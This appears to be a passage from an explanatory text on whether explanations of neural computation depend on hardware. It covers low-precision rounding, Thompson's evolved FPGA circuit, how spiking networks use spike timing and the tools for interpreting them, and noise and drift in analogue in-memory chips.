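Low precision can also make it harder to find an explanation. Automated circuit discovery removes one connection at a time and measures how much the output changes. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this method worked badly on GPT-2 when they reduced both weights and activations to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The researchers could not measure some of the changes because rounding turned them into zero or lost them when the network added them to larger numbers. Keeping only the component under test at 32 bits, with attention components elsewhere at 8 bits, largely solved the problem.

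### Whether rounding error is noise

To a user who sends the same prompt twice, rounding error looks like *trial-to-trial noise*, the variation in one device's behaviour when the same input is repeated. But it comes from a difference the user cannot see, such as the batch size. An engineer who has recorded the requests, the software and the type of GPU can rerun the calculation and reproduce every bit, including the rounding errors, whereas nobody can replay the electrical noise in an analogue device. Different types of GPU may round differently, but two working GPUs of the same type should agree when they run the same program, so an engineer does not need to study each one separately.

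Fixing the order of addition makes interventions easier to interpret. If a researcher patches an activation and the batch size changes at the same time, either change could be the reason the model chooses a different token. When the order is fixed, any difference between the runs with and without the patch comes from the patch. On a noisy physical device, the researcher would have to repeat both runs many times and compare averages.

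Researchers can also change the arithmetic to find out whether a behaviour depends on it. If a circuit has the same effect in BF16 and FP32, its explanation probably does not need to mention rounding. OpenAI's linear network should behave differently in a 64-bit format, where the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹⁰²². Its activations would no longer underflow, so its three layers should act like a single linear layer and its accuracy should fall.

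All of this requires control over the software. A researcher who uses a model through a company's server usually cannot see the batch or choose the kernels, so they have to treat the variation as random. The company could still reproduce a particular answer if it had kept the necessary records.

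## Thompson's evolved circuit: a digital chip used as an analogue one

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) let a search program arrange the parts of a digital chip in any way that worked. The circuit had no clock, and the program did not have to follow the design rules that let engineers treat a chip as digital. An explanation of the resulting circuit may not apply even to another corner of the same chip, whereas an explanation that includes a GPU's rounding rule applies to every working GPU of that type.

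### A search without design rules

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which is a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip containing a grid of small logic circuits, or cells, and a user sets their functions and connections by loading a string of bits. The XC6216 has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and can also pass signals between its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure, 18 for each cell. Each connection inside the chip carries signals in one direction only, so the program could try any string of bits without joining two outputs and damaging the chip.

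The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock or a capacitor charging through a resistor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that passed once through all 100 cells would come out within half a microsecond, but a single cycle of the wave lasts 100 microseconds at 10 kHz and 1,000 at 1 kHz. Thompson recalls that many people thought the task impossible.

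The search program was a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored the resulting circuit. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from parents picked at random but with a bias towards high scorers. It had a 70 per cent chance of joining part of one parent's string to part of another's, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

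To score a circuit, Thompson's equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, which gave a reading i. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts)|.

A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the tones. The absolute value means that either tone can have the higher voltage. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. When he set both to 1, small errors in the integrator's readings gave these useless circuits a score that the search could not improve on. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, which also failed. A slight improvement can change the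 average voltage without changing any bit.

Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits needed about two weeks. The table shows how the best circuit's output changed.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
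| 1,400 | Mostly high | Mostly low |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes in the output | High, apart from rare spikes in the output |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The intermediate circuits did not behave like digital logic. At generation 220, part of the output oscillated faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage hovered slightly below its normal high level. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and without a clock, a gate in a feedback loop can change its own inputs before its output has settled.

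### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson tried to find out which parts of the best circuit from generation 5,000 mattered. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. Since nobody knew how these cells behave in unclocked loops, he assumed that any input to a cell might affect its output, even if the cell's logical function did not depend on that input. About half of the cells and wires had no route to the output.

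He then *clamped* cells, fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell and measured the circuit's fitness again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. The program used longer tests than the genetic algorithm had, but still missed some cells near the top left corner whose effects were tiny individually but noticeable together. For these, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. He could eventually clamp all but 32 of the 100 cells at once without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

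A few of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of those near the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used that cell's output. Thompson reported severe damage only from clamping this cell, though popular retellings often claim that disabling any one of the unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to distinguish the tones. He suggested that the cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not test either mechanism.

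According to the wiring diagram, clamping an unconnected cell should do nothing. Thompson discovered this error only because he also intervened on parts that the diagram left out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues later found that the same precaution was necessary for detecting faulty explanations of the 6502.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a closer analysis in 1999. The circuit was hard to study because test equipment cannot reach the individual cells inside an FPGA, and no practical simulation includes every physical property of silicon that a circuit might use (Layzell, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, 1998). Thompson and Layzell could route an internal signal to one of the chip's pins and measure it there, but the extra wiring sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour they were trying to observe.

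They first drew the circuit as though every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The drawing had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops that broke the rules of digital design. It still correctly described the circuit's behaviour while the input was 1. A gate such as OR outputs 1 whenever either input is 1, whatever the other input is, and gates of this kind broke all the loops in A and B. Every gate in those two parts settled at a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds. Part C fed its output back to itself in a loop, which held the circuit's output steady.

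The output changed only when the input fell from 1 to 0, and its new value depended on how long the input had just been high. This was 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz wave and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz wave. The output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling.

Yet the circuit appeared to be inactive during the pulse. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level. Thompson and Layzell monitored at least one signal from each loop while the circuit was working correctly, and saw no activity. They also built a two-cell detector for very brief circulating pulses, and it detected none.

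Suppose the output is low and a pulse arrives. In the logic diagram, every gate has the same value at the end of a 50-microsecond pulse as at the end of a 500-microsecond one. But the output then goes high after the short pulse and stays low after the long one. One state of the proposed algorithm therefore has two successors, which is how the map failed in the changed four-state system.

The circuit's ancestors provided more direct evidence against the logic diagram as an explanation of its behaviour. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. Its immediate predecessor did not respond to frequency, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had altered details such as where a cell got an input that its function did not use. An explanation at the level of logic gates therefore could not account for the difference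 in behaviour.

In the final circuit, the loops in part A begin to oscillate when the input falls, and the length of the previous pulse affects how they begin. Parts B and C convert the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to simulate it. The conversion depends on the exact delays between part A and the other two parts, and the mysterious cells all lie on or beside the path of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells, so the cells seem to help by adjusting the delays.

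Thompson and Layzell could not find out what kept a trace of the pulse's length while the circuit was inactive. They ruled out several possibilities, including hidden oscillations and the time the chip takes to warm itself up. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse. They simulated the circuit with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, and also built a version from separate small chips, but neither ever distinguished the tones.

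### The wrong level of description

The logic diagram was a false abstraction map because Thompson had dropped the design rules that would have made it accurate. If he had used a clock and only the connections that designers permit, the same cells would have behaved as the diagram shows.

Much of the later analysis can still be summarised in three steps. Something on the chip changes slowly while the input is high. When the input falls, the amount of change determines how part A starts to oscillate. Parts B and C turn that oscillation into a steady 0 or 1. If the map includes a variable for the slow change, the circuit is in different states after short and long pulses, so each state can again have a single successor. As with Maley's analogue computers, the explanation has to include a physical quantity but can leave open which one.

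Another circuit of Thompson's supports this reply. Layzell describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, again without a clock. Each gate had a delay of about a nanosecond, yet the circuit oscillated only 4,000 times a second. Analysis of the simulation showed that the circuit combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. Two signals at 10.000 and 10.004 MHz, for example, drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second. Researchers could explain this circuit even though it had no clock. They could read every signal in the simulation, which they could not do with the tone discriminator.

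The explanation of the tone discriminator is still incomplete at its most important point, because nobody has identified the quantity that the variable for the slow change represents. Researchers therefore can't set that quantity directly, as they can set an activation in a transformer. Thompson and Layzell could change it only indirectly, by changing the length of the pulse. This opacity comes from unreadable states, and better equipment might remove it.

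The partial explanation was still useful. Unclocked circuits can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a five-second test during evolution would not reveal such a fault. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit kept time, but they concluded that such a fault was very unlikely because every high half of the wave returns the gates to the same fixed state.

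### Other temperatures and other silicon

Changing the chip's temperature changed which frequencies the circuit could tell apart. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C. At 31.2 °C, the final circuit's output was a steady 5 V for every frequency Thompson tested above 4.5 kHz, a steady 0 V below 1.6 kHz, and pulsed in between. When he heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 V. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 V. Heat moved the boundary between the frequencies the circuit treated as low and high upwards, and cold moved it downwards. A clocked digital circuit, by contrast, usually gives the same answers until it nears its temperature limit and then fails abruptly.

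Thompson also loaded the strings from the final generation into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The fitness of the previously best string fell by about 7 per cent. Another string came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness in the new region, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best string got worse, though another one worked perfectly there. He and Layzell later found that the circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type, so the 1,800 bits did not fully determine what it did.

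A commercial circuit needs to work on every copy of a chip. Thompson proposed to breed such circuits by testing each string on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a string that relied on one chip's quirks would score badly on the others. He pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, he continued evolving the final population from the earlier experiment on five FPGAs held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These included temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, but nothing guaranteed that a circuit would work under untested conditions.

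Adrian Stoica and colleagues used a different method to evolve networks of transistors, testing some circuits in each generation on real hardware and others in simulation. Evolution then favoured circuits that worked in both, and these could not depend on physical effects missing from the simulation. Gordon and Bentley add that Stoica's group proposed the opposite too, rewarding circuits that behave differently on hardware and in simulation, to find designs that use effects the simulation leaves out.

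These methods control how far a circuit depends on its hardware. If a circuit works on several chips, an explanation can probably leave out whatever differs between them. The explanation may still need to mention physical properties the chips share, such as the delay of a typical cell.

### Recent replications

Such experiments largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because other manufacturers did not publish what each bit in their chips' configuration files did. Engineers later worked out the file format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used that chip to evolve unclocked circuits again in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021).

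Whitley and colleagues first designed a simple oscillator by hand, a chain of cells connected in a loop, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. It worked on all four, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. They then evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate, a task that Thompson had also set. The circuit reached the target on the chip it evolved on, although its rate varied by up to 100 Hz. On two other chips it gave no measurable output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The normal behaviour returned once the chip had cooled.

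The hand-designed oscillator also depended on physical delays and had no clock, but its frequency varied by only about 6 per cent from chip to chip. A circuit can therefore use a chip's physics without being tied to that chip. The evolved circuit had evolved on only one chip, so there was no selection against relying on that chip's peculiarities.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of the tone discriminator itself, also on an iCE40. The new set-up could load over 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier ones. The replication shows that the task does not require an XC6216, but a circuit evolved on a different chip may keep time differently.

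### Stating, finding and predicting

Researchers can state most of what is known about Thompson's circuit in three steps that do not mention silicon, though these steps do not explain the timing mechanism. They could not have found the steps by reading the 1,800 bits, because two circuits with the same logic diagram behaved differently. Thompson and Layzell needed the working chip, because their simulation and their rebuilt version both lacked an effect that only the original silicon supplied, and so failed. Researchers also have to load the bits onto a chip and test it to learn how frequently the output will switch in warm weather, or whether the circuit will work on the next chip from the same factory, because the three steps do not predict either.

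## Spiking networks: when timing carries the information

Thompson's circuit distinguished two tones by the length of a pulse, and nobody found out what on the chip measured that length. In a *spiking network*, units send brief pulses called spikes, and the time of a spike can carry information. But a designer chooses the equation that governs the timing, and an ordinary digital computer can run it. Spiking networks are therefore a good test of whether an explanation that depends on timing also depends on hardware.

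### A neuron that leaks

An ordinary artificial neuron works out its activation from its present inputs. A spiking neuron also keeps a running total, its voltage, from one input to the next. In the standard model, the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, the voltage V follows

dV/dt = −V/τ + I(t),

where I(t) is the input and τ is the decay time, in which the voltage falls to about 37 per cent of its value if no input arrives. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage resets.

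Suppose τ is 10 ms, each incoming pulse adds 0.6 to the voltage, and the threshold is 1. The first pulse raises the voltage to 0.6. If a second pulse arrives 1 ms later, the voltage has decayed to 0.6 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.54, so the pulse raises it to about 1.14 and the neuron spikes. If the second pulse arrives 20 ms later, the voltage has decayed to about 0.08, so the pulse raises it to only about 0.68 and the neuron does not spike. The neuron spikes if the gap between the two pulses is shorter than about 4.05 ms.

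A description that includes only the number of pulses puts both cases in the same state, "two pulses received". That state has two possible successors, so the map fails in the same way as it did for the changed four-state system. Adding the voltage to the description fixes the map.

The order of the pulses also matters if the inputs have different weights. If one input adds 0.9, another adds 0.3, and they arrive 5 ms apart, the voltage reaches 1.08 when the weaker pulse comes first but only 0.85 when it comes second. A delay on a connection lets the neuron detect longer gaps. If input A fires 20 ms before input B, and A's pulse takes 20 ms longer to travel, the two pulses arrive together and trigger a spike. Jeffress's delay lines for locating sounds work this way.

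In theory, spike timing can carry far more information than spike counts. Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, consider spikes accurate to 1 ms. Over 10 ms, a neuron can produce 11 different spike counts but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns of spikes and gaps. In practice, noise and the difficulty of decoding such patterns reduce this advantage.

### How much trained networks use timing

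Spiking networks are awkward to train because a spike is all or nothing. A slight change to a weight usually changes no spikes, so backpropagation doesn't show which way to adjust it. The usual solution is a *surrogate gradient*, which calculates the adjustments as though each neuron's response were a smooth curve, even though the network runs with real spikes. Yu and colleagues asked whether networks trained this way learn to use the timing of spikes or only their number.

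The first experiments used artificial tasks. In one, the two classes differed in the gap between paired spikes and partly in the number of spikes. A network scored about 95 per cent. When random spike times replaced the real ones, its score fell to about 75 per cent, the most that counting spikes alone could achieve. In another task, the class depended on which two of three groups of neurons fired together, and the spike totals were balanced. The network was almost always right, whereas guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

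Speech is a harder test. Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD) contains spoken digits in English and German, and Spiking Speech Commands (SSC) contains 35 command words. In both, a model of the inner ear converted the recordings into spikes on 700 channels. Some channels fire far more for some words than for others, so even a plain network given only the spike counts can recognise many words. To remove this clue, Yu and colleagues discarded a few recordings and the channels that were often silent. They then deleted spikes at random until each remaining channel had the same number of spikes in every recording. The table shows the accuracy on the equalised recordings.

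| Dataset | Counts only (chance) | Spiking network without delays | Spiking network with learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHD | 5% | 23.32% | 47.86% |
| SSC | 2.8% | 14.69% | 32.60% |

Both kinds of network used timing, and learning one delay per neuron roughly doubled their accuracy. These scores don't measure how much the networks rely on timing in the original recordings because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, deleting spikes also destroys much of the timing information. They therefore also disturbed the spikes in the original recordings. The accuracy of networks with delays fell to the count-only level once random times had replaced about 80 per cent of the real ones.

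When Yu and colleagues shifted every spike separately, by random amounts with a standard deviation of 25 ms, accuracy on SHD stayed more than 10 per cent above the count-only level. When they shifted all of a neuron's spikes by one random amount of the same typical size, the advantage disappeared. A shared shift preserves the gaps between a neuron's spikes, so the networks must have relied mainly on the relative timing of different neurons. Deleting spikes at random was the most destructive change because it removes both count and timing information.

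Yu and colleagues also played the recordings backwards to networks trained on normal speech. Reversal preserves every spike count, so an explanation based on counting predicts no loss of accuracy. But the networks did worse on the reversed SHD recordings than a network that only counted, and reversal hurt accuracy more in networks with delays. Scrambling some of the reversed spike times improved accuracy, presumably by removing the misleading order. On the equalised recordings, accuracy stayed above chance even in reverse, because gaps and coincidences survive reversal. Yu and colleagues call this sensitivity human-like, since people can't understand reversed speech either. This is weak evidence of similarity, because any system that had learned the order of sounds would have the same trouble.

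### Moving one spike at a time

Average accuracy does not show which spikes an answer depends on. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested this dependence on 100 SSC recordings. The network had 3.3 million parameters and classified 86.08 per cent of the validation recordings correctly. Its input was a table of spike counts, with 140 groups of channels and 5 ms time bins. Dikmen reran the network for each of the 725,070 possible moves of a single count into the bin before or after it.

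The shifts changed the network's answer in 25,820 cases, or 3.56 per cent. Of these, 5,157 made a right answer wrong, 9,031 made a wrong answer right, and 11,632 replaced one wrong answer with another. A randomly chosen shift therefore raised expected accuracy slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent. But of the 84 recordings the network had classified correctly, 13 had at least one shift that made the answer wrong, and five of those 13 accounted for 93 per cent of such shifts. One recording had only one such shift among 6,941.

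An explanation that ignored differences of 5 ms would correctly predict the effect of more than 96 per cent of these shifts. No simple rule identified the rest. Dikmen found no reliable difference between shifting a count earlier and later, between shifts at the start and end of a word, or between shifts in high and low channels. Recordings where the network's answer only narrowly led the next-best one tended to have more harmful shifts, but the recording with only one harmful shift had an unremarkable lead. The shifts are smaller than most real disturbances, which would move many spikes at once, and Dikmen does not present them as a model of physical noise.

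Of the shifts that did not change the network's answer, 88 per cent still changed the output of its last block. Among all shifts that changed that output, the size of the change hardly predicted how far the right answer's lead would move. The typical correlation within a recording was only 0.05.

Dikmen then used activation patching, as researchers do with transformers. The network has two blocks, each with an attention component and a "local" component that combines nearby time steps. During a run with a harmful shift, Dikmen overwrote one component's output with its value from the unshifted run. The table shows how often this restored the right answer.

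| Component overwritten | All harmful shifts | Average over the 13 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first block | 77.18% | 92.93% |
| Local, first block | 71.22% | 92.31% |
| Attention, second block | 77.64% | 91.26% |
| Local, second block | 41.17% | 78.51% |

The columns differ because a few recordings contain most of the harmful shifts. Restoring any one of several components is often enough to correct the error, so the experiment does not locate it in a single place. The differences between attention and local components were not statistically reliable.

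In two smaller networks, Dikmen found that the last step uses only the number of spikes from each neuron, counted over the whole recording and over quarter-second windows. Out of 1,297,705 shifts, 89,176 in one network and 72,380 in the other changed the timing of the final layer's spikes but none of these counts, so the output stayed the same. A map from spikes to counts is therefore exact for that step, although the same kind of map would fail if applied to the input.

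### The claim that spikes defeat existing audits

Neuromorphic chips can run spiking networks directly. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that auditors will not be able to examine neuromorphic systems with existing methods: testing outputs, inspecting weights and activations, or reading training records.

One of their reasons is that the spikes are *asynchronous*, meaning that no shared clock synchronizes them. To draw a heatmap of what the network attended to, an auditor would have to correlate the spikes of millions of neurons to within microseconds, and they expect the result to be "unintelligible in human time". Their other reason is that many of these chips learn while in use, so the weights an auditor inspected last week may have changed. Under *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, for example, a connection typically grows stronger if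 its spikes arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they arrive just after.

Kashif and colleagues conclude that dynamical-systems analysis must replace *feature attribution*, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. A dynamical-systems analysis would describe how the state of the whole network evolves, including which patterns it settles into, how its parts synchronise, and how large a disturbance it can absorb.

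The paper does not test any interpretability tool on a spiking network. Its most detailed example, IBM's NorthPole chip, ran a transformer language model with 4-bit weights, so it provides little evidence about spikes or learning on the chip. Several existing tools provide better evidence.

### Tools for explaining spiking networks

Attribution methods for spiking networks already exist. Dikmen reports that Youngeun Kim and Priyadarshini Panda published *spike activation maps* in 2021, heatmaps that use the gaps between spikes to show where and when a network's internal activity is prominent. These maps show that attribution can take timing into account, but they rely on observation alone, so an active region may have no effect on the network's answer.

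A causal model can include timing exactly. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026), each neuron has a true-or-false variable for each time step, which is true if the neuron fires at that step. A logical formula gives each variable's value from the spikes that reach the neuron at that step and from the neuron's stored voltage. Kar and colleagues prove that a pattern of firing satisfies all the formulas if and only if the network could produce it.

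They used the model to explain how small networks recognise handwritten digits. An explanation is a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output at a given time step, and removing any pixel from the set loses that guarantee. For networks that distinguished three digits, the explanations contained between 98 and 214 of the 784 pixels on average. Finding one took six to eleven hours with the original method and three to eight minutes with a more compact encoding.

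Kar and colleagues also tried SHAP, a popular attribution method, on the same task. On average, 47 per cent of the pixels it marked as relevant had no working connection to the network's hidden layer. This supports the complaint about feature attribution, but the error is not caused by spiking. SHAP estimates relevance only from sampled inputs and outputs, so it could also mark unconnected pixels as relevant in an ordinary network.

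The causal model also has limits. Its neurons do not leak, its weights can only be 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1, and its image encoding does not use precise spike times, which would have needed more steps. Because it has a variable for every neuron at every step, it is as unwieldy as the full trace of a transformer's arithmetic, and a list of 200 pixels does not provide an algorithm for recognising a 5.

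Another approach is to build neurons that are easier to interpret. A plain leaky neuron responds most strongly to constant input. In *FiTS*, Choi and Chung (2026) add a second variable that pushes the voltage back after it rises, which makes the neuron respond most strongly to a particular frequency. They derive a formula that links this frequency to the strength of the push, so training can adjust the frequency directly and a researcher can read it off afterwards. Other parameters control how long different frequencies take to affect the voltage.

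Compared with plain leaky neurons in similar networks, these neurons raised accuracy from 79.34 to 94.38 per cent on SHD and from 69.17 to 78.23 per cent on SSC. On another speech dataset, neurons in the second layer shifted towards lower frequencies than those in the first. A researcher can learn what each neuron responds to without recording any spikes. But the neurons' preferred frequencies do not explain how the network combines their responses to recognise a word. The method also works only for networks built from these neurons.

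Papadopouli and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, looked for groups of neurons in an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. Each neuron's group, or *functional ensemble*, consists of the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes correlate with its own more than chance would explain. Once the number of group members firing together passed a threshold, the neuron became more likely to fire as that number rose. The group's activity reliably indicated the image's class only in the rare moments that many members fired together. Shuffling the network's weights destroyed this structure.

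The groups make a large network easier to describe, and the method measures synchrony, one of the properties Kashif and colleagues want auditors to study. But the method finds the groups by correlation, and correlations were misleading on the 6502. Papadopouli and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether silencing a group would stop the neuron it predicts from firing.

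None of these tools produces a short algorithm for a large spiking network, but they show that researchers can attribute, intervene on and model spikes without giving up existing methods. Dynamical-systems analysis could add to those methods, particularly for networks with feedback, but Kashif and colleagues have not shown that it must replace them.

### Weights that change in use

In all of these studies, the networks' weights stayed fixed after training, so the tools do not answer the objection about learning. If a chip follows a known learning rule, its weights are variables like its voltages but change more slowly. An explanation can give the rule and the starting weights, and Abreu and Pedersen's criterion already requires it to include any change that affects the answers. In a simulation, the researcher can save every weight after every update.

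This may be impossible on a chip. Kashif and colleagues point out that the updates happen in analogue or low-level digital circuits, which makes them hard to record, freeze or reproduce. The difficulty is in reading the system's state, and it would remain even if the system had a short description.

They suggest a partial remedy. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a connection changes, so an auditor could track the

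weight-change ratio = weights changed in a period / total weights.

If 2,000 of a chip's million connections changed during an hour, the ratio for that hour would be 0.002. If the ratio rose suddenly, the auditor would need to test the earlier explanation again. A low ratio is limited evidence that the explanation still holds, because it does not show which weights changed or by how much. Kashif and colleagues write that microscopic differences in weights can alter the behaviour of a whole network.

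### Simulated time and physical time

The objection about asynchronous spikes confuses dependence on timing with dependence on hardware. The rule "spike if two pulses arrive less than 4.05 ms apart" refers to timing but not to silicon or nerve tissue. Timing can be a variable in an algorithm, just as the carry is in addition. Dikmen's network depended on differences of 5 ms even though it ran on ordinary processors. The computer could take a microsecond or a week to calculate each 5 ms step without changing the answer, because those milliseconds are numbers in the program.

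The size of the time step can matter, though. Choi and Chung's formula for a neuron's preferred frequency assumes continuous time, but their program updates each neuron every 4 ms. In a trained network, the neurons' actual preferred frequencies differed from the formula's by 0.76 Hz on average and by up to 7.4 Hz. A second formula that included the step reduced the average error to 0.0019 Hz. An accurate explanation of the simulated network therefore has to include the step size, much as the explanation of OpenAI's linear network had to include a rounding rule.

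Researchers can replay simulated time. When Dikmen reran all 25,820 shifts that had changed an answer, the GPU gave the same answer as before every time, and an ordinary processor agreed on all but 26. Replay also helped to trace a fault. Reversing the order of the recordings in each batch changed 531 of 9,981 answers. The published code had rearranged its data in such a way that, in a full-length batch, a single neuron's 200 time steps came from 200 different recordings. Once Dikmen kept the recordings separate, their order made no difference to a single bit of the scores. (The experiment with shifted counts had processed one recording at a time, so the fault did not affect it.)

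An asynchronous chip has no numbered steps to replay, and a spike takes effect when it physically arrives. In the example neuron, two pulses 4.0 ms apart bring the voltage to 1.002 and trigger a spike, while pulses 4.1 ms apart reach only 0.998. An extra delay of 0.1 ms in one connection would therefore change the outcome. The rule would still be correct, but nobody could use it to predict the spike without knowing when the pulses arrived. To repeat the run, someone would have to deliver the inputs at the same times as before, and the chip would have to respond in the same way. On analogue chips, noise in the spike times prevents that.

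None of the experiments described here measured how often such errors change a network's answer on an asynchronous chip. Yu and colleagues' simulations suggest that the pattern of errors matters as well as their size, since a shared shift in spike times did more damage than separate random shifts. Unequal connections on a chip could produce a similar shift by delaying all of a neuron's spikes by the same amount. But delays on a chip are usually far shorter than 25 ms, and engineers could measure a constant delay and include it in the explanation.

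Researchers can explain how a spiking network works without naming its hardware if they include the delays and decay times as numbers. If the network runs in software, they can also look for the explanation there, where they can record or change every spike. That explanation will predict what an asynchronous chip does only if the chip's physical delays and decay times are close enough to those numbers, which engineers have to check by measuring the chip.

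## Analogue chips: noise and weights that fit only one device

An analogue chip stores each weight of a trained network as a physical property of a tiny device. A GPU uses exactly the weights in the network's file, but on an analogue chip those weights are only targets. The physical weight used in the computation never quite equals its target or the same weight on another chip.

### Multiplying with voltages and conductances

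An analogue array multiplies a network's inputs by its weights and adds up the products in one step. *ROMER* (2026), which is about running language models on such arrays, describes a grid of memory devices. Each device stores one weight as its *conductance*, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows of the grid. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the devices in a column merge in one wire. The output of a column is therefore

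I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

A larger current represents a larger number, so this is analogue computation in Maley's sense. Converters at the edges of the array turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the output currents back into digital numbers.

Suppose a column has two devices with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 V and 0.1 V. The currents are 10 × 0.2 = 2 microamps and 20 × 0.1 = 2 microamps, so the ideal output is 4 microamps.

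Now suppose the real conductances are 10.4 and 20.6, which is 4 and 3 per cent too high. The output is 2.08 + 2.06 = 4.14 microamps every time. Differences between nominally identical devices that stay the same from run to run are called *fixed-pattern noise*. An engineer can measure the error once and divide every later output of the column by 1.035, which brings 4.14 back to 4.00.

Electrical noise also makes each reading slightly different. Four readings of the same column might be 4.25, 4.05, 4.20 and 4.06 microamps. No fixed correction can remove this *trial-to-trial noise*, because it changes unpredictably from one reading to the next. Averaging the four readings, which gives 4.14 microamps, reduces the random part of the error but leaves the fixed part. The table assumes that single readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 microamps.

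| Source of error | One reading | One reading after calibration | Average of 100 readings without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pattern noise | 0.14 too high | 0 | 0.14 too high |
| Trial-to-trial noise | About ±0.10 | About ±0.10 | About ±0.01 |

The calibration factor of 1.035 fully corrects the output only for the pair of inputs in the table. With the second input switched off, the corrected output is 2.08 / 1.035, or 2.01 microamps instead of 2. To remove the remaining error, an engineer would have to adjust each device separately.

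*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that writes a conductance, reads it back and adjusts it towards its target several times. A small random error remains, called programming noise. This error stays fixed while the network runs, but writing the same weights to the same chip again produces different errors. Two copies of a network can therefore differ even if they have run on the same chip.

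Conductances can also drift. In phase-change memory, a common material for these arrays, they fall over time. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), a review of the field, describes a correction that rescales the outputs by the average drift. If every conductance had fallen by 5 per cent, dividing the outputs by 0.95 would restore them exactly. But some devices drift more than others, and a single factor can't correct for those differences.

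### Mortal computation

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered a network that learns on hardware whose connections and responses vary in unknown ways from one copy to the next. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his conclusion that the learned weights would be "only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton called this *mortal computation*, because what the network has learned dies with the hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since a copy runs just as well on another machine.

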